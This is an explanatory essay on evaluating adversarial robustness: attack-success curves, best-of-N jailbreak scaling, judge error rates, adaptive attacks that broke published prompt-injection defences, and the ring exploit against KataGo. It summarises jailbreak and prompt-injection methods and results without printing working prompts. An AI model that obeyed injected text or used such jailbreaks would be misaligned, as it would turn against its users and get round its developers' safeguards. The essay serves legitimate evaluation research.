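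Defenders have also made attacks take longer, as the UK institute's 10 minutes and 7 hours show, so the cost of attacking a particular system can rise as well as fall. But a measured cost goes out of date, and a developer who wants a claim to last needs to leave a margin below it. Suppose the attackers of concern can spend $5,000, and the cheapest known attack costs $14,200. A claim that the system resists them would hold on the day of the test but fail once a new tool cut the cost to a third. The developer could state a smaller budget, say $1,000, or repeat the test whenever a better attack appears. Either way, the developer should report the budget with the date of the test and a description of the attackers' tools.

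## Plotting success against budget

A test against attackers who can spend $1,000 is of little use to a reader worried about attackers who can spend $5,000. An *attack-success curve* plots attack success against attack budget, so readers can look up the budget that matters to them. It also shows how much a somewhat larger budget would help the attacker.

### Curves for image classifiers

For image classifiers, researchers usually plot *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it falls as ε grows.

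An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one number per picture, the smallest change that makes the classifier fail. Suppose an attack finds smallest changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for five pictures. Robust accuracy is 100% below 0.01, 80% from 0.01, 40% from 0.02, 20% from 0.05 and zero from 0.09. A *minimum-norm* attack searches for these smallest changes directly. A *fixed-budget* attack looks for any failure within one value of ε, so the evaluator has to repeat it on each picture with different values of ε.

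Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every picture. With no limit on ε, an attack should always succeed, so one that still fails on some pictures is faulty. For the same reason, the success rate at this end of the curve can't be used to judge the classifier. The evaluator should instead report the mean or median change that the attack needed.

An attack's success rate cannot fall as ε grows, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one did. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at ε = 0.5. A curve that breaks either rule points to a mistake in the test.

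A curve that passes these checks may still overstate robustness, because a better attack might find smaller changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best curve that all of them together could produce. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. An evaluator using the second library would have overestimated the classifiers' robustness.

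Most attacks on images improve the altered picture in small steps, called iterations. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore includes a second curve of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If an attack reduces two classifiers to zero accuracy, the one that takes 100 iterations to get there resists that attack better than the one that takes 10.

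How much this matters depends on how hard it is for the attacker to run each step. A white-box attacker can run the steps on a private computer, and Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For this attacker, the curve is mainly a check that the attack has finished. It should level off, so that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the success rate. A black-box attacker has to query someone else's system, perhaps more than 100,000 times, so the whole curve matters.

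Even a level curve may mean only that one attack has stalled. Dong and colleagues tested a classifier that adds random noise to its calculations. Its accuracy stayed near 80% against two attacks that were each allowed 20,000 queries. A third attack with the same allowance cut it to 48.6%, and a white-box attack cut it to 23.5%. Dong and colleagues suspect that the noise gave the first two attacks false feedback about which changes were helping.

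The curves of two classifiers can also cross. Dong and colleagues found that one well-known defence was more accurate than another at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found such reversals are common. They ranked 20 defences for small photographs at a range of limits on straight-line distance, and 17 moved by at least five places as the limit changed. A leaderboard that uses a single ε would miss these reversals.

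Scionis and colleagues run a collection of minimum-norm attacks, keep the smallest change any of them finds for each picture, and rank defences by the area under the resulting curve. Ranking by area avoids choosing an ε, but the area doesn't show whether a defence is strong against small changes or large ones, so they recommend looking at the curve as well.

The method can also save work. Extra queries can only reveal smaller changes, so they can only lower a defence's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one without running the other 8,000 queries. This assumes the established defence's curve is close to final, since a better attack might lower that one too.

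### Success within k attempts

For language models, the budget on the horizontal axis is often the number of attempts, k, and the curve gives the share of requests that the attacker breaks within k attempts. For a single request, the chance of a success within k independent attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A test set contains many requests, each with its own p, and the curve is the average over all of them:

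S(k) = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Averaging p across requests before applying the formula gives the wrong answer. If p is 0.2 for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average is 0.1, and the formula gives a 65% success rate within ten attempts. The true rate is 45%, and it can't exceed 50% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

To measure S(10), an evaluator could make 100 attempts on each request and calculate the chance that ten of them, chosen at random, include at least one success. If 2 of the 100 succeeded, the chance that the ten include neither is 90/100 × 89/99, so the chance of at least one success is about 19%. Averaging this chance over all the requests gives S(10), which is one point on the curve. The same 100 attempts can be used to calculate S(k) for any k up to 100.

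The ranking of two systems on such a curve can reverse as the budget grows. Suppose system A gives a harmful answer on half of all attempts for 5% of requests, and never for the others. System B gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts for every request.

| Attempts per request | System A: requests broken | System B: requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
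| 51 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who tried each request once would find A 25 times worse than B, but one who tried each request 1,000 times would find B more than 12 times worse than A. Both results are correct, so the choice between the systems depends on how many attempts real attackers get. A may be the greater worry if the company closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests, but B is the greater worry if attackers can automate their attempts and open new accounts. A's developer can work on the few requests on which it fails, while B's developer might do better to limit attempts.

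Real curves cross in the same way. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks up to 100 calls each to the target model for each of 200 harmful requests. Against the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, an attack called TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of the request. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

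Results for the Best-of-N attack suggest that which of two models is more robust can depend on the budget even under a single attack. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N broke 96% of requests to the smaller Llama model and 93% to the larger one, so the larger one looks slightly more robust. But the attack used an average of 27.4 calls per request on the smaller model and only 23.0 on the larger, counting 100 for each request it never broke. This average equals the area between the success curve and the 100% line, so the larger model's curve must have been above the smaller one's at some smaller budgets. The gap at 100 calls is only six requests out of 200, though, and may be due to chance.

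The ranking of attacks also depends on which resource the evaluator counts. Some attacks use a second language model, a helper, to write their prompts. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, an average of 3.9 per request, made heavy use of its helper. He et al. then designed an attack that used both models sparingly. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls to the target, with an average of about seven calls to the helper.

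### Why many curves follow a power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the attack broke 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most models the results were close to the formula

−log S(k) = a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a *power law*, and it appears as a straight line when both axes have logarithmic scales. When S(k) is close to 100%, −log S(k) is almost equal to the share of requests that are still unbroken, so the formula describes how that share shrinks. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to a b of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many attempts roughly halve −log S(k).

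This power-law decline is surprisingly slow, because for a single request the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, it is 37% for 100 attempts but only 0.004% for 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests behave this way, and showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests with very different values of p.

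After k attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the requests whose chance p of being broken on each attempt is well above 1/k, and hardly any of those whose p is well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. If p were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that share would be 1/k. The exact unbroken share, which is the average of (1 − p)^k, would be 1/(k + 1), almost the same when k is large.

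In real test sets, many more requests have p close to zero. Suppose the density of requests near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), with b less than 1. The share with p below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but harder requests always remain. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a curve can follow a power law only if p is distributed this way near zero.

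Their explanation also accounts for an exception. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because none of the requests had a p small enough to keep failing through all the attempts. The same should eventually happen with any finite test set, since one request must have the smallest p and there are no harder ones to slow the curve after that. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the power law was never exact, and that the faster growth some researchers have reported at very large k may be due only to the limited size of their test sets.

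### Curves that level off below 100%

System A's curve levels off at 5% because the system never fails on the other requests. A real curve can level off for the same reason, or for reasons that have little to do with the model.

A success curve may level off because the attack has run out of things to try. One attack in *Fair ASR* consists of eight fixed templates, each sent once per request with the randomness of the model's answers turned off. It succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, and its curve has to stay level after the eighth call because no templates remain.

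The test may also have been too short. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a large share of requests never failed in 100 attempts, although the curves were still rising. By the rule of three, a request that survives 100 attempts could still have a p as high as 3%. About 90% of system B's requests would survive 100 attempts, and most of those would fail by the thousandth.

Corrections made after the test can flatten a curve too. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the program stopped working on a request as soon as its automatic judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of these successes, the requests were counted as unbroken, but the program's remaining attempts on them were never made. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off for this reason. Uncorrected false successes push the curve up, because every extra attempt is another chance for the judge to report one.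 *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that submitted harmful requests repeatedly without any jailbreak. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, while a language model that graded the answers put it at 50%.

The check for image attacks therefore doesn't apply here. Raising ε permits changes that were previously forbidden, until success is certain, but raising k only permits more attempts of the same kind, so an attack that works correctly may never reach 100% success.

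### Predicting success at untested budgets

Making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests takes up to 1.59 million answers, so evaluators want to predict success at large budgets from a shorter test. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted its power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict success at 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

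A simpler method estimates p for each request from its share of successful attempts and puts the estimates into the formula for S(k). This goes wrong for the hardest requests. If a request has a p of one in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 attempts will succeed. The evaluator would then estimate its p as zero and predict that no attempt will ever succeed, when there is actually a 63% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts.

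Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the distribution of p across all the requests together. They assume that it has the shape of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit two parameters, α and β, to the numbers of successes. Near zero, the density of a beta distribution is proportional to p^(α−1), so α plays the same role as b in the power law. If S(n) is the success rate measured at n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

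S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The unbroken share is 40%, and ten times as many attempts multiply it by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That leaves 16% unbroken, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Their largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous for a safety claim than predicting too high.

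The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. But the fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and has to be estimated again if any of them changes. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that a single beta distribution did not fit its attack, which broke some requests on nearly every attempt and others hardly ever.

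A company with many users faces a different problem, because they send a great many different queries instead of repeating a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous the worst of these queries will be. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each query in a small test, the probability p that it produces the harmful output.
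2. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare queries with such high scores are.
4. Extend the line to much rarer queries, such as the worst one in 90,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, that share fell to 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word had an average error of about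 a factor of 1.5.

Harmful answers can come from many low-risk queries as well as from the single worst one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

Measuring probabilities this small by repetition would take an enormous number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a shortcut called importance sampling. The evaluator steers the model to misbehave more often, then corrects for the steering. Suppose the steered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and is 10,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those answers. The original model's rate is then 10% divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000. The evaluator must be able to steer the model and calculate the probability of its answers, so the method suits developers better than outside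 evaluators.

All these predictions assume that later attempts or queries are of the same kind as the earlier ones. An attacker who learns from refusals or switches to a better method breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, for example, the attack needed about 6,000 attempts per request to break 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when combined with another known technique. Even a perfect prediction for the original attack would have been more than 20 times too high for the combined one.

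A curve of first successes also does not show how much easier the next success may be. In the same study, a successful variation worked about 20% of the time when it was sent again. An attacker who needed thousands of attempts to get the first harmful answer might therefore need only about five more to get the next one.

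## Counting successes correctly

An attack-success curve rises whenever the judge marks an answer as a success, even wrongly. Errors that hardly matter when the attacker gets one attempt can account for most of the measured successes when the attacker gets a hundred.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

FAR.AI documented the judge behind its leaderboard unusually well. The judge, a small language model called GPT-5.4-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies with the request, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. An answer counts as a success if the first two scores are at least 0.75 and the third is at least 0.5. To check the judge, members of the red team labelled 600 answers by hand. Timm and colleagues report that the judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 harmless answers (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246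 real successes (23.6%).

Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and this judge wrongly flags each answer with probability f = 2.3%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. This is the usual formula for k attempts, with the judge's error rate in place of the attack's success rate.

| Attempts per request | Requests that appear broken |
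|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

A perfectly safe system would therefore appear to fail on nine requests out of ten after 100 attempts. Because the check included only 354 harmless answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%, and the system would appear to fail on between 67% and 99% of requests after 100 attempts. The judge did worse on chemical weapons, wrongly flagging 5 of 66 harmless answers. At that rate, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on about 90% of requests after 30 attempts.

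Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts increases. If an attack works on 10% of attempts and the judge misses 23.6% of those successes, the recorded rate is 7.6%. The misses delay the first recorded success by about 30% on average, but don't prevent it.

FAR.AI's own results are mostly safe from false successes, because a universal jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. A judge with a 2.3% error rate would almost never wrongly flag 54 of 72 harmless answers. Missed successes are a bigger problem because they can push a working jailbreak below 75%, as they may have done for biological weapons. The same judge can therefore make a system look too weak in a test that counts any success in many attempts, and too strong in a test that requires most attempts to succeed.

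The published error rates may also be slightly too low. According to the original labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless answers and missed 28.5% of successes. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 18. This corrected some human mistakes, but it could only reduce the judge's error count, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the judge and the labeller agreed, where both might have been wrong.

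The table assumes that the judge's mistakes fall evenly on all requests. If they all fell on a tenth of the requests, at a rate of 23%, only that tenth would appear broken after 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* gives a real example of uneven mistakes. It made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests to a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One judge recorded at least one success on every request. A second judge recorded none on 5 requests, and on 39 requests the two judges never counted the same answer as a success.

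A hand check of 500 answers suggested that only 14% of the answers the first judge counted as successes were harmful. For the 20 hardest requests, the check covered 97 answers that only the first judge had flagged, and 2 were harmful. The first judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, more than enough to produce a false success in 10,000 attempts. Since the hardest requests determine whether the curve reaches 100%, the end of the curve was the least trustworthy part. But the 39 requests without a success both judges agreed on were not necessarily safe, because the second judge caught only 30% of the harmful answers that either judge had flagged.

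### Re-checking every claimed success

The remedy is to have someone read every answer the judge flags before counting it. For the imaginary system that never fails, 100 attempts on each of 100 requests would produce about 230 flagged answers. Reading them would take 19 hours at five minutes each. In the Qwen experiment, the first judge flagged about 174,000 answers, which would take 2,900 hours to read even at one minute each.

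An evaluator who only wants to know which requests the attack succeeded on can stop reading answers to a request after confirming one success. If 14% of flagged answers are genuine successes, this takes about seven readings on average, but would take about 50 for the hardest requests. The attack has to continue whenever the evaluator rejects an answer. Otherwise the evaluator will count too few successes, as happened when *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* abandoned requests after false successes.

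Checking the judge in advance takes less effort but does not replace this work. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence, because judges can behave differently on each. They compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the gap between them varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. But by the rule of three, a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless answers could still have an error rate of 3%. At that rate, 95% of requests would appear broken after 100 attempts. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could make only about one mistake in 2,000 harmless answers, and showing this would take nearly 6,000 labelled answers without a mistake. For attacks that make many attempts, Beyer and colleagues therefore also recommend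 screening the successes by hand.

A panel of other models can do the re-checking more cheaply. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using up to 7,826 requests on subjects from insults to malware. Five judge models from different companies re-checked every answer that the first judge had flagged, and an answer counted as a success only if at least four of them agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the attack and the model.

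Differences this large can reverse a comparison. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the first judge flagged about 49% of attempts by the PAIR attack and 16% of those by TAP. After the re-check, PAIR's success rate was 7.7% and TAP's was 8.5%, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because PAIR covered only part of the list of requests. Requiring only one or two votes made Opus 4.8 look weaker than Claude Fable 5.1, while requiring three or more made it look stronger. Claude Fable 5 ranked as the most robust of the three under every rule.

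The panel reviewed only the answers that the first judge had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. Models can also make the same mistakes as each other. An evaluator who relies on a panel should still have people read a sample of its verdicts and some of the answers that the first judge passed as harmless.

### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates (ASRs) may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and sets two conditions for comparing ASRs. First, the underlying probabilities must be comparable, which requires the same target quantity, the same way of combining attempts and the same definition of success. Similarly, a drug is not necessarily better because its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year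 rate. Second, each ASR must accurately measure its own probability.

Comparisons of jailbreaks can give one attack more attempts than another. One study of the model Llama 2 13B Chat reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older attack, GCG. The study collected 392 answers to each request for its own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but collected only one for GCG. If a request produces a harmful answer on 1% of attempts, at least one of 392 answers will be harmful 98% of the time. GCG produces 500 prompts before settling on its final one, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of those.

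The study attributed its success to changing the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. *Comparison requires valid measurement* repeated the experiment and found that a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but slightly raised it on others that had almost never succeeded, and a slight chance per attempt is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

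Refusals can also change what a success rate measures. In Franco's study, TAP succeeded on 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 often returned no answer, and when only answered attempts are counted, the rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The rates over all attempts are more relevant to misuse, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply, while the rates over answered attempts are more relevant to a developer considering whether to make the model refuse less.

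The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. One research team noticed that its two judges often misclassified a safe reply characteristic of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the definition of success can matter. It tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three methods of judging the answers. The first method looked only for refusal phrases, the second used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third used a language model to grade how specific and convincing each answer was.

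| Test | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain request sent 100 times, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The trained classifier gave this attack a much higher score than the language model did, but gave DeepInception, an attack that uses a fictional scenario, a much lower one. The classifier was therefore not simply stricter or more lenient than the language model.

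The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for another attack, DeepInception. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception got one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran each version once on 50 requests and do not claim the differences are statistically significant.

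The last row gives a baseline for the attacks. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when each was sent once, but one researcher's informal reading found that about 42% succeeded within 100 tries, close to the language model's figure. With the same judge, none of the eight attacks had scored above 30% on Llama 2, although each had been allowed far fewer than 100 answers.

### Coverage across configurations

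Most automated attacks have adjustable settings, and different settings may work on different requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call the share of requests broken by at least one configuration *union coverage*. They used 100 requests to measure it for PAIR and for bijection learning, which they ran in 36 configurations.

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best single configuration | All configurations together |
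|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |

The best configuration fell 18 to 33 percentage points short of the total. A developer who fixed only the failures it produced would leave the others open to anyone who changed the settings.

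With bijection learning, the best configuration got one try at each request, while all the configurations together got 36, so part of the gap between their success rates may come from the extra attempts. Trying the best configuration 36 times on each request would show how much the variety of settings adds.

False successes also accumulate across configurations. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of a safe system's answers would record at least one false success for 57% of requests after 36 tries each, which is more than the 43% recorded for Llama. The Mistral results are somewhat reassuring. In 15 of the 36 configurations, the judge flagged none of the 1,500 answers, so its error rate on answers of that kind was probably below 0.2%. It may have made more mistakes on other kinds of answer, so the Llama figure in particular needs checking by hand.

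### Whether the answer is useful to the attacker

A judge can confirm that an answer is detailed and relevant without knowing whether it is correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker jailbreaks it. The method uses questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. The researchers first record how often the model answers correctly, then make it refuse these questions, and finally use a jailbreak to get it to answer again. The jailbreak tax is

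(accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The 60% is measured only on questions where the jailbreak succeeded, so a low success rate does not by itself raise the tax. A high tax would mean that many recorded successes are confident but wrong answers.

This is less reassuring for the newest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested its 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The more capable the model, the less the jailbreaks reduced its performance. For the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, nearly all the jailbreaks caused minimal loss. Losses tended to persist on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and were substantial in a preliminary test on tasks with many steps, which may be closer to what a weapons project would require.

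The questions were harmless, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that now protect Anthropic's models. The study therefore shows mainly that getting past the safeguards does not have to make the answers worse. But at least one method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, defeats deployed safeguards and barely reduces the model's accuracy.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it counted were correct, and Timm and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to rely on the tax for protection. That is sensible for a safety standard, but the study tested only Claude models, so it does not show that the answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were accurate. Experts would have to check a sample of those answers.

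### What to report

Readers can interpret a success rate only if the evaluator also reports:

- what counted as a success, and whether anyone checked that the answers were correct;
- how often the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers and missed harmful ones, for each system and attack, and how many of the claimed successes a person re-checked;
- how many attempts each request received, counting every configuration;
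- when the attack stopped, and whether it resumed after a reviewer rejected a success;
- how often the plain request succeeded with the same judge, settings and number of attempts.

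## Single failures that did change what was known

Some failures matter before anyone has measured how often they happen. If a developer claims that a system resists attackers within stated limits, one failure within those limits shows that the claim is false.

### Defences broken on their own terms

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences for image classifiers. A leading conference had accepted papers on all nine that year, and each paper argued that its defence withstood attackers who knew how it worked. The new attacks stayed within the limits set in the original papers, such as changing each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They broke six defences completely and a seventh partly. Under attack, four of the six classifiers got every picture wrong and the other two got 5% and 9% right, while the seventh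 got 55% right.

An eighth defence, by Madry and colleagues, trained the classifier on attacked pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, but Athalye and colleagues concluded that its claims held, because its inventors had not promised more. Counting failures would not have distinguished this defence from the one that scored 55%, whose claims did not hold.

All seven broken defences spoiled the gradient, some of them unintentionally. The gradient is a calculation of which small changes to a picture would do most to cause an error, and standard attacks on image classifiers rely on it. Small changes could still cause errors, but the usual tests could no longer find them. The result is useful beyond the nine papers because any later defence that spoils the gradient is suspect, however well it scores. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, such as random guessing that finds failures the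 standard attack has missed.

Seven years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar for twelve defences of language models. Some of these defences target jailbreaks. Others target *prompt injections*, in which someone plants text in a document or web page to divert a model from its user's task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and checked the successes by hand. For four of the defences, the change was:

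| Defence | Success rate of earlier attacks | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Near zero | Every case tested |

Of the other eight defenses, three failed against at least 98% of adapted attacks and another three against more than 90%. The two most resistant, PIGuard and MELON, failed against 71% and 76%.

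These results refute some claims more directly than others. A reported 2% success rate for a particular list of attacks may be correct even if a new attack succeeds 96% of the time, but the new attack refutes the broader claim that the defence protects people from attackers. MELON is a clearer case. It relies on a hidden prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know, yet attacks made without any knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, so MELON failed under its own assumptions. With full knowledge of the defence, the rate rose to 95%.

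Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A filter that made attacks ten times as hard could still show a 90% attack success rate in their tests. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that the original evaluations were too weak, but much weaker evidence about which of the twelve defences is worth having.

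### A flaw that superhuman Go programs share

Wang and colleagues measured how often their attacking program beat KataGo and how much computing it took to train. They knew before they started that KataGo had weaknesses, because no existing computer can play Go perfectly, so finding one more position that it misplayed would have taught them little.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounding and capturing that group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough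 to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50 when it examined ten million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector, offered a likely explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, a player can follow it in every direction and count the empty points beside it until the group ends. KataGo's network seems to have learned a rough version of this method. When the group forms a ring, the count never reaches an end, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and rates the group as much safer than it is. The method works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so training did little to push the network toward a better one.

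If this explanation is right, other programs trained in the same way should also misjudge rings, and teaching KataGo about a few particular rings might not help with the rest. A post called *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* considered whether KataGo almost has the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or has so many flaws that a new attacker would always find another.

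Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

1. **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings.
2. **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this.
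3. **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The first two repairs worked well against the attackers that the programs had trained on. For example, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker after practising with rings. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, for 8% of the computing that the defence had used. They tested new attackers on all three defences, with these results among others:

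| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
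| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the gift attacker took 6% of the computing used to train the program it beat. The last attacker in the nine-round series took 26%, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This weakness was new, but nearly all the other attackers had found another way to use rings, varying their size, their position and the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. The programs could handle one version and still lose to the next, so they had not learned the general idea of a ring, which an amateur picks up easily. KataGo had more than a couple of bugs, but most of the successful attacks came from one gap in what it had learned,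 so neither possibility in the post was quite right.

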